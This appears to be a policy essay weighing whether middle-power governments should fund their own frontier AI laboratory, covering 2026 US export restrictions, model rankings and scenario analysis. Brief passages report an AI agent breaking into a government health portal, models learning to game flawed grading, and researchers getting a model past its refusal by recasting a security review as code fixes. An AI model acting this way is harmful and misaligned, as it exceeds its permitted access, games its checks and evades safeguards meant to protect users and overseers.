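# Should a middle-power government fund its own frontier AI laboratory?

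## What is a frontier AI laboratory, and which countries lack one?

A frontier AI laboratory is an organisation that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models and keeps doing so as the standard rises. In December 2026 the leading ones are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind. Every other country gets its most capable AI from abroad. Since 2023, politicians and policy researchers in several of these countries have debated whether governments should fund their own laboratories.

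### What a laboratory does

A laboratory produces a model, which is a very large collection of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In the first stage, pre-training, a program feeds the model a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model slightly better at predicting what comes next. One run can use tens of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models train and run, for weeks or months. Even a model behind the frontier can have a trillion parameters, as the French company Mistral reports for Large 4, launched in October 2026.

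A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text convincingly but does most jobs badly, so the laboratory trains it further on tasks. Staff set problems with answers that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests. They let the model make many attempts, then adjust its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Staff must write both the problems and the marking software carefully, because a model trained with flawed marking software learns to get high marks without solving the problems.

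Before committing to a big training run, researchers test designs, mixtures of data and training recipes in many smaller runs. Most of these experiments fail, and developing a model costs much more than its final training run. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and test software by themselves, now do much of this daily work, so a laboratory with a strong model has some help in making the next one. Answering users' requests brings in money and shows the staff where the model fails, but it also takes up accelerators that the researchers want.

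A frontier laboratory needs computing power, skilled people, data and capital. Skilled people are scarce because few have run training at this scale. Purpose-built tasks and usage records are now as important a source of data as text from the internet. The laboratory needs capital up front because it must pay for chips and salaries long before it has paying customers. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that countries outside the United States and China are severely short of nearly every critical input, from talent and data to chips.

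A laboratory must keep improving its models to stay at the frontier, because a finished model falls behind as others advance. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on sufficient hardware. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though the model had not changed. Meanwhile, the best closed model had climbed to 368 on the scale Raschka used, from below 337 in August. A laboratory that had matched the leaders in early June and then stopped would have been about six months behind by December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was that far behind on the day of its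 release.

### Where the frontier stands in December 2026

Most people in this debate compare models using the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests that the firm Artificial Analysis runs on every major model. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index on 27 October. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability now each make up a quarter of the score, and 60% of the total comes from tests with private questions or answers. On 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives the scores of Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, and Raschka's gallery of models gives the score of Mistral Large 4.

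| Model | Developer | Country | Score, index version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | United States | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 47 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | United States | 36 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | Alibaba | China | 20 |

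The lower half of the table is the part relevant to Europe. Muse Ember, which Meta markets on its low price, scores ten points above Large 4, the largest model Mistral has ever made. Qwen 3.8-27B scores six points below Large 4 and is small enough that people often run it on their own machines. Large 4 does respectably on knowledge work (40.6) but poorly on science (13.0) and coding (18.9).

Mistral's Large 4 did better on an earlier version of the index. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported in October that it scored 38, when Claude Fable 5.1 had recently scored 53 on a closely related version. That score made Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, though it trailed open models from four Chinese developers. Mistral had called it competitive with the strongest open models anywhere.

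South Korea had held third place only weeks earlier. In late August, the Korean outlet Edaily reported scores of 47 for Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, and 42 for Upstage's Solar Pro 4, with lower scores for models from the conglomerates SK Telecom and LG. Claude Opus 5 led that month with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These scores can't be compared with those from the current version of the index, so they show only that Korea's best model was about 16 points behind the leader on the tests used at the time.

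Japanese and Canadian models must have ranked lower than Mistral's in October, since Mistral's ranked highest of all those the firm had tested from outside the two leading countries. Their developers mostly have other goals. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) describes Canada's Cohere as a seller of AI to businesses and Rakuten's models as built for Japanese speakers. Tokyo's Sakana AI advertises performance at the level of Anthropic's Mythos, but it uses American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts, so it depends on them as much as any other customer does.

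How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier matters a lot to the argument, because a country can get them almost for free. Raschka's estimate of three months is at the short end. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the software nonprofit Mozilla put the gap at 4.4 months in September, close to the research group Epoch AI's four months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

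The shorter estimates may understate how far the open models trail. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score in private well before they release anything. When Artificial Analysis switched to mostly private tests, the gap between the open models and the leader immediately grew from 3 points to 12. The gap may have looked smaller before partly because public test questions were in the training data, but the firm changed several of the subjects at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to that alone.

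### Middle powers, and a laboratory that Britain sold

Writers on AI call countries without a frontier laboratory "middle powers", but they define the term differently. Chatham House means countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want to influence it. That definition rules out a national frontier laboratory before anyone has estimated its cost. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines a middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some power over how companies use the models. Its list includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting demanding rules for AI providers. A narrower definition is more useful for a decision about spending on this scale: a country with substantial economic or technical strength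 but no frontier developer, such as the UK, France, Germany, Canada, Japan or South Korea.

France and Canada are hard to classify because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues classify them by training compute. California's law on frontier AI sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and both companies were below it at the end of July 2026, before Mistral released Large 4, according to published estimates. But a fixed threshold is a poor guide because the frontier keeps moving, and a company could cross it and still be far behind, as Mistral's scores suggest.

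Britain is the odder case, because one of the world's leading laboratories, Google DeepMind, is in London but belongs to Google. DeepMind, which now makes Gemini, began there as a start-up, and Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss and a warning to any government that wants to keep a promising company, though many people at the time took it as a vote of confidence in British AI.

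Britain kept the jobs, the wages and much of its standing in the field. DeepMind produced the vast majority of the top AI papers that researchers in the UK published in 2020. But Britain gave up control to a company in California, which decides what the laboratory builds, who may use the result and on what terms. An independent DeepMind might not have become a frontier laboratory, though. It was spending about £1 billion a year before Google merged it with its other AI research group in 2023, and it is not obvious who in Britain would have paid that.

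### Four things people call "sovereign AI"

Governments that want to depend less on foreign AI usually say they want "sovereign AI". *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) defines this as a policy of putting models, infrastructure and data under the control of domestic actors. Chatham House defines it as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, which is broad enough to include the United Arab Emirates, a country that gave up on full independence in return for privileged access to American systems. Because the term is so broad, it helps to think of a ladder of options, in which each rung costs more than the one below and leaves less under foreign control.

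**Local data centres** are at the bottom. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer opened in October 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia chips. It cost about $100 million, most of it from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. A country with such a machine decides where its data is stored and who can use the chips, but it still has to get the chips from an American company, and the data centre doesn't include an AI model.

**A tuned open-weight model** is the next step up. Taiwan spent $7.4 million on TAIDE, which takes Llama, Meta's open model, and trains it further on Taiwanese government and media text. Nobody can take back weights that a country has already downloaded, but they become outdated, and the next version depends on a foreign company choosing to publish one. Singapore moved to this approach with SEA-LION, a family of models for eleven Southeast Asian languages. Its engineers trained the first version from scratch,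 at 3 to 7 billion parameters, then built the second on Llama and the third on Google's Gemma. Open models can also be hard to run. The weights of Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier flagship, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for serving them lists 64 or more accelerators. A government that wants the best open models therefore needs data centres as well.

**A fast-follower** trains its own models and aims to stay a steady number of months behind the frontier at lower cost. The leading Chinese companies are in roughly this position, whatever their ambitions, and Mistral is further behind but trying to reach it. Fast-followers depend on the leaders more than they seem to. Many observers believe that part of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several of the companies deny it. Tom's Hardware expects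 their lag to grow to as much as nine months now that Washington has tightened the rules on renting out chips and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation.

**A frontier laboratory** is the highest of the four levels, and the only one at issue when people ask whether a middle power should fund its own. A government can decide against one and still choose any of the other three.

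### How the proposal arose

The idea was first costed in Britain in 2023, some months after the release of ChatGPT. The think tank Labour for the Long Term urged the Labour Party, then in opposition, to pledge £11 billion for "BritGPT", a publicly funded British model, and the computing to go with it. That June, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for a new national AI laboratory, Sentinel. According to Times Higher Education, they thought the UK "overly dependent" on DeepMind and wanted to wind down the functions of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, which they thought had not kept the country at the cutting edge. The institute's director, Adrian Smith, called their comments about it ill-informed.

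Sentinel was more modest than BritGPT in that it would work with companies to test, understand and control AI, rather than compete with them for sales. Blair and Hague imagined it growing into an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory. They insisted that it have the money and freedom to work at the cutting edge, and said it would be better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to matter. The government of the day took up the testing part of the proposal. Its taskforce on AI models became what is now the AI Security Institute, which examines models built by others.

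The debate revived after June 2026, when an American export directive made foreign governments look harder at their reliance on American models. Some supporters of building want a jointly governed project like Airbus, the aircraft maker that Europeans set up together to compete with dominant foreign rivals. Chatham House calls the interest in such schemes aspirational but growing. It opposes trying to match the leaders and says flatly that the EU will not become one, but it favours pooling money for shared infrastructure and for models in chosen fields. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, regards the urge for sovereignty as a miscalibrated reflex and wants middle powers to concentrate on governing how people use AI. Leicht still agrees with supporters of building that a country without a frontier developer suffers the disruption AI causes and gets few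 of the gains.

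## Can a country rely on buying American models?

Between June and September 2026, four restrictions blocked or delayed foreign users' access to new American models. The most drastic was the June directive that revived this debate. It was the only one to interrupt a product already on general sale, and it lasted nineteen days. Some supporters of national laboratories say these restrictions prove that nobody abroad can count on American models. Sceptics see them as a few brief disruptions, most of which Washington reversed.

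### The Pentagon dispute and the spread of Mythos

The year's first dispute began in late February, when the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the two sides had settled into an uneasy truce by the start of July, and Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts. The dispute was about what the American military could do with the models and did not involve foreign customers. But officials had shown that they would use national-security powers against an American laboratory that foreign customers also depend on.

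Meanwhile, Anthropic was sharing Mythos, its most capable model, more widely abroad. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In early June Anthropic expanded access to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Some of these organisations were foreign governments.

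On 9 June Anthropic gave its partners a new version, Mythos 5, and put Fable 5 on general sale. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. A week later a minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### How the June directive worked

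On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable.

Officials had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. According to Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had asked to assess the research, Fable refused when the researchers asked it to review some code for security problems. They then asked it to fix the code, and manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift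 export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). Anthropic later found that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Moussouris also thought the requests were ordinary defensive work.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations also let it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls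 on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave that danger as the reason for the order. But the order covered every foreigner in the world, and Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for that.

American export law covers more than shipments. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter extended the idea to the use of a model over the internet. On this theory, Anthropic was exporting when a Canadian engineer used Fable, whether in Toronto or San Francisco.

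The rule applied to foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, since the rule also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and one peer complained in the Lords that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes. Anthropic left its other models running.

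The legal basis was doubtful. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies had relied on that advice. Members of Congress were also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users never see Fable's weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic had released any technology to them.

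The government's likely reply is that access to a model makes distillation possible. The essay finds this weak too, because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from one to something like its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the case was no longer urgent.

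### What customers lost, and how they got it back

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that customers abroad lost Fable, the best model on the market, without warning or any remedy in their contracts. Some businesses had built it into their daily operations, and their work stopped halfway through. But they could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so most of them fell back one generation.

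The loss was more serious for people who defend computer networks, because Mythos has few close substitutes for that work. In an open letter, 42 security leaders at companies such as Adobe, Nvidia and Sophos told the Commerce Department that it was disarming Western defenders while doing little to hinder attackers, who could use other models. But if those models were nearly as good as Mythos, the defenders had not lost much either.

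American organizations got access back first. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). All of them were in the United States. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with officials when its foreign Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos.

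*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the concessions Anthropic made to get this far. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to warn officials of serious ways around its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. But the filter rejects harmless coding requests more often, so customers got back a slightly worse product.

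OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, 20 according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Stack, whose names it had shared with the government. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) says the government barred a public release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company acted at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The limit also applied to Americans, and the government later removed it. For a few days at the end of June, though, almost nobody abroad could use the newest model from either company. A country that buys from two American suppliers is safer if one of them gets into trouble, but the US government can restrict both.

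### Britain's testers lose their early access

The September restrictions concerned who could see new models first. Anthropic launched two more models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. tbreak reported from the United Arab Emirates that Fable 5.1 was generally available but that the company limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. For the first time, Britain's AI Security Institute was therefore unable to test an Anthropic model before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

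The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, explained the gap in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Britain had not been singled out. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

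On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* names the Office of the National Cyber Director as the source of the request. A senior American official said the government's policy for every new frontier model was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw it. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra early, which is consistent with that policy only if American testers had finished with the model first.

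A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, though the UK government played down its importance. The day before the request, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

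In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. This is limited evidence that access was restored, because the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether the institute ever got Mythos 5.1 or early access to either company's models. Narayan told reporters that ministers were very confident they could test the newest models, but that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

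### A revocable privilege, or a passing disruption?

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances. The year's events support them on the country's power to do this. Anthropic withdrew a product worldwide the same day it received a government letter ordering it to, though it said publicly that it thought the order was mistaken. The government had published no criteria for such an order and at first made no exception for allies. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

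The reversals also left Washington with more influence over releases than before. Anthropic has promised it early access, and OpenAI has accepted that officials will know who its first customers are. By September, Washington could rely on a request instead of a formal order. Foreign customers can challenge an order in an American court, as one company tried to do in June, but it is much harder for them to challenge a supplier's decision to comply with a request.

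The more relaxed reading is more convincing about motive. None of the restrictions was meant to punish an ally or win a concession from one. Officials were worried about hacking, and for the first two weeks the shutdown hurt Americans as much as anyone. The companies also badly want foreign customers. In June Anthropic was advertising a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, which planned to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models.

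But that share sale also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid fights with the White House. A company that wants foreign revenue will lobby to keep its markets open, but it can't promise a foreign government that it will succeed. The companies also don't object to the power itself. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, and its complaint in June was that the government had not followed one.

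The restrictions were also partly about foreigners. The legal justification in June was the risk of foreign military use, and Americans regained access to Mythos before foreign partners did. In September the stated policy was that allies should wait until American systems were secure. That policy is hardly hostile, but under it allies get the most powerful models later by design.

Whether a country can rely on American suppliers therefore depends on what it wants from them. In 2026 they reliably supplied the models they sell to the public, except for nineteen days with one company. But by the autumn, a country already needed American approval to use the strongest hacking models or to test new models before release. Winter-Levy expects these restrictions to become more aggressive if AI progress speeds up and the best models pull further ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is slower, Washington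 would have less reason to impose them.

### How much 2026 can tell us about a longer cut-off

Nineteen days is too short to show what a long cut-off would do. Most customers could wait, or use an older American model in the meantime. If Washington withdrew the older models too, a country would have to turn to open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could then stop its companies from publishing new models.

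The June shutdown was also unusual because it hit American companies, which probably helped to end it. Foreign customers had powerful people on their side, including the security leaders who signed the open letter. A ban on one country would have fewer opponents in the United States. It would also be easier to enforce, because a company can block a country by location and billing address without checking anyone's passport. Such a ban could last much longer than nineteen days. But the government would need a reason to impose one on an ally, and there is no example of such a ban in 2026.

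The courts might also limit what a president can do. If judges ruled that using a model remotely is not an export, the Commerce Department would need new powers from Congress before it could repeat the June order, though it could still make requests.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare relying on American models to relying on GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. European governments paid for their own system, Galileo, despite their alliance with Washington, because no assurance could be fully credible. The comparison is good evidence of how governments react to this kind of dependence, but little evidence of how likely a cut-off is. A government that thinks a cut-off unlikely could still want its own laboratory as insurance, if losing access would do enough damage to justify the cost and the laboratory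 did not itself depend on American chips.

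## What would a country gain by owning a frontier model?

Owning a frontier model is worth a very large sum only if several things are true at once. Supporters of building one rely on four premises:

1. The best models give whoever has them a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. The United States may withhold those models, even from allies.
3. Second-best models will not do.
4. A coalition of middle powers could build a frontier model of its own.

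Leicht (2026), a sceptic, gives the fullest statement of this case in *The Moonshot*, written on the weekend of the June shutdown. The piece argues that critics dispute only the premises, because anyone who accepts them has to conclude that a country needs its own frontier AI, however high the cost. That goes too far, because a country that "could build" a frontier model might have a one-in-ten chance of success or a nine-in-ten chance, and the price matters much more at one in ten.

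### The evidence for each premise

The best evidence for the first premise comes from hacking, where Washington thought Mythos dangerous enough to cut off every foreigner's access. Elsewhere, supporters mostly argue from analogy. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, points to high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to be microseconds faster, and expects AI to make competition in other industries almost as tight. Governments could also struggle if companies and citizens used strong models to flood them with filings and legal challenges, and officials had only weak models to process them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further, claiming that once AI does most AI research, the best model also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow. But its forecast assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes, which is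 close to the point in dispute.

The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, ridicules the prediction that frontier models are central to all value and that Europe will be finished in five years without them. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) objects more mildly that a model near the frontier is good enough for most uses, from manufacturing to healthcare and shipping, though some military systems may need the very best.

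The restrictions of 2026 make the second premise the best supported of the four. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that by late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with Mythos. An executive order has since given the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. Access may also be turning into a diplomatic favour. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites this as a sign of things to come.

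People who dispute this premise accept that there will be delays but doubt that Washington would cut an ally off completely, because that would ruin the credibility of American exports for years. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* separates three risks for a buyer: rising prices, rationing when computing power runs short, and a cut-off. Keeping several suppliers protects against rising prices, and spreading contracts across data centres in several countries helps with rationing. Only the risk of a cut-off gives a country a strong reason to want its own model, and even then Leicht thinks a weaker model from a dependable ally might serve as a fallback.

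The third premise is true of contests but doubtful for most other work. A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters needs a model that drafts them well, but a bank fighting off hackers needs one at least as good as theirs, however good that becomes. Leicht counts hacking, financial trading and some services sold at scale as contests. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, at a fraction of American prices. oiip's *The Great AI Game* concludes that countries other than the two leaders can get all the AI they strategically need without building a frontier model, as long as open models keep catching up within months. The supply of open models might not last. Leicht saw signs that Chinese firms were giving up on publishing their weights, although Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

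The third premise makes the fourth harder to meet, because if second-best models are useless, a national laboratory that ends up six months behind is useless too. Leicht accepts this and says that a project that fails to reach the frontier is not worth pursuing as an answer to a cut-off.

Almost nobody thinks one middle power could reach the frontier alone, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) rules it out. The hope is that several could do it by pooling resources. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the EU share research and supercomputers with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. They would start from behind. In 2024 the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models, and the rest of the world released 13. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* cites Airbus and CERN as precedents for pooling. CERN is the weaker comparison because it has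 no customers to win and no rival trying to stay a few months ahead.

The members might not hold together. Leicht expects that the EU, Canada and Australia would join but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea reliably would, because they need American security guarantees. Washington could also win members over one at a time by offering data-centre investment and exemptions from export controls. At Davos in January, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. Nine months later, Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* described the response as patchy, but it also gave an example of unity working. When President Trump threatened to invade Greenland, European leaders backed Denmark and prepared trade counter-measures, financial markets reacted badly, and Trump settled for a security pact.

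### Four futures, and whether owning a model pays in each

How much a country would gain also depends on how the technology develops. In the Carnegie Endowment's October paper, Winter-Levy and two co-authors build four scenarios by varying the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium, meaning how much more useful the best models are than free or cheap substitutes.

In the paper's Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a few develop systems that others can't easily copy, because the leaders have the most computing power, block distillation and keep their methods secret, while Washington enforces its chip controls. The last column of the table applies the scenarios to ownership, a narrower question than Carnegie's.

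| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Does owning a frontier model pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Yes, if the country can get there at all |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Perhaps, if allies get a low tier |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rarely |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | No |

A model would be worth most in Chokepoint World, the future that supporters of building have in mind, but a newcomer would also have the least chance of succeeding there. The secrecy, chip controls and huge computing requirements that keep the premium large would hinder a European or Japanese laboratory as well as a Chinese one. In this scenario, Carnegie advises some middle powers to hold something the American AI industry needs, such as a critical stage of the supply chain, so that Washington hesitates to cut them off.

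A laboratory has better prospects under Tiered Access. A late starter has time to catch up if progress is slow, and catching up is worth something if the premium is large. How much a country gains then depends on its tier. A country whose army and security services get the best models under an agreement gains little from building its own, while one that gets models two generations old could gain a lot.

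When cheap models can do nearly everything the best ones do, a country gains most by putting the cheap ones to work. Fast progress makes adoption more urgent, because firms and ministries have to reorganise repeatedly, and a national laboratory would compete with them for money and skilled people. If progress is slow, there is little reason to build a frontier model except to keep some expertise in the country.

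Carnegie notes that the two variables are not independent. Suppose open models trail the best ones by four months. If the best models improve by one point a month on some scale of usefulness, the gap is four points. If they improve by five points a month, the gap is 20. So a steady lag of a few months, which is roughly what the estimates for 2026 show, is compatible with either a small premium or a large one. Benchmark scores don't show which it is, because nobody knows what the 18 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are worth to a shipping company or an army.

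### When a lead of a few months matters

The main reason to expect a large premium is the idea that small leads compound, which Leicht explained to the interviewer Tom Reed in June. Suppose an American firm's AI finds a better material a few months before a European firm's does. If products take 24 months to come off the production line, the lead hardly matters, and Leicht thinks this is realistic for the near future. But if AI also speeds up manufacturing, the American firm can build the better product sooner, test it, feed the results back into the system and start the next round. It might also patent discoveries before anyone else makes them.

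In a hypothetical example, countries A and B make the same product, and each generation of it is 10% better than the last. A gets every new AI model three months before B.

- **Slow factories.** A generation takes 24 months in both countries. A ships each one three months before B, so A's product is 10% better for three months out of every 24 and the two are equal for the other 21. A's average advantage is 1.25%.
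- **Fast factories.** Research and production speed up together until a generation takes three months in both countries. B is now always one generation behind, so A's product is 10% better all the time. This would hurt B's exporters, but the gap does not grow.
- **Fast factories with feedback.** A's better models and fresher test data keep its cycle at three months, while B, which also starts three months late, needs four. After two years A has finished eight generations and B five, so A's product is 33% better. After four years the count is 16 to 11 and the gap is 61%.

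Faster AI progress makes a fixed lead more valuable, but the lead compounds only if it also helps the leader advance faster than its followers. This is most likely to happen in AI research, since laboratories use their own coding agents to build the next model. Yet the British government's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones shrank between 2025 and July 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a compounding lead. Distillation may explain part of that, in which case the leaders could pull away once they learn to prevent it.

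The example is also about access, and a country can get prompt access without owning a model. If Washington delays a model by roughly two months, as it did with Mythos, a national laboratory helps only if it is less than two months behind the Americans. Even Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model, was about two months behind on the day it released K3.1 Pro. A middle power whose laboratory did slightly worse than Moonshot would do better to wait for the American model. The laboratory would be valuable if the delay were much longer, or permanent.

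### Control, money, people, language and leverage

Supporters also claim gains that don't depend on a decisive lead. The strongest is control over the AI in weapons and public services. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples of private suppliers withholding a service in wartime. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading to attack Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in the area. More recently, Planet Labs, an American satellite company, withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request.

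Both cases involve a service that the supplier has to keep running, so they are much more relevant to a model that an army uses over the internet than to one whose weights are on the army's own machines. A country can get the second kind from an open-weight developer, or perhaps by contract from a closed one. Gupta adds that a country building its own model still needs foreign chips. Owning the model would therefore remove the model supplier's veto but leave the chip supplier's.

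The second gain is money. A country with a frontier company can tax its profits, while a country without one may lose tax revenue as AI displaces workers and firms. Under Leicht's plan, which is modeled on Airbus, the governments would also own the laboratory, carrying the early risk and selling part of it later if it succeeds. Leicht admits that this amounts to a volatile and badly diversified sovereign wealth fund. A government that mainly wants a share of the profits could instead buy shares in the American laboratories, which have already reached the frontier, as they go public. Forethought recommends this, with guarantees of access as part of the deal.

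A national laboratory might also keep researchers at home and bring back some of those who left for California. They would pay taxes, train others and start companies. But Britain has gained most of these benefits from Google DeepMind without owning the company. The United States Studies Centre, writing about Australia, suggests simply giving people better incentives to live, work and study there.

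Others want models that work in their languages and reflect their values. Elanor Huntington of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has warned that foreign models may not be culturally appropriate there. The usual reply is that adapting someone else's model is enough. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national model. A Ukrainian contributor wrote in a foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report that sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer.

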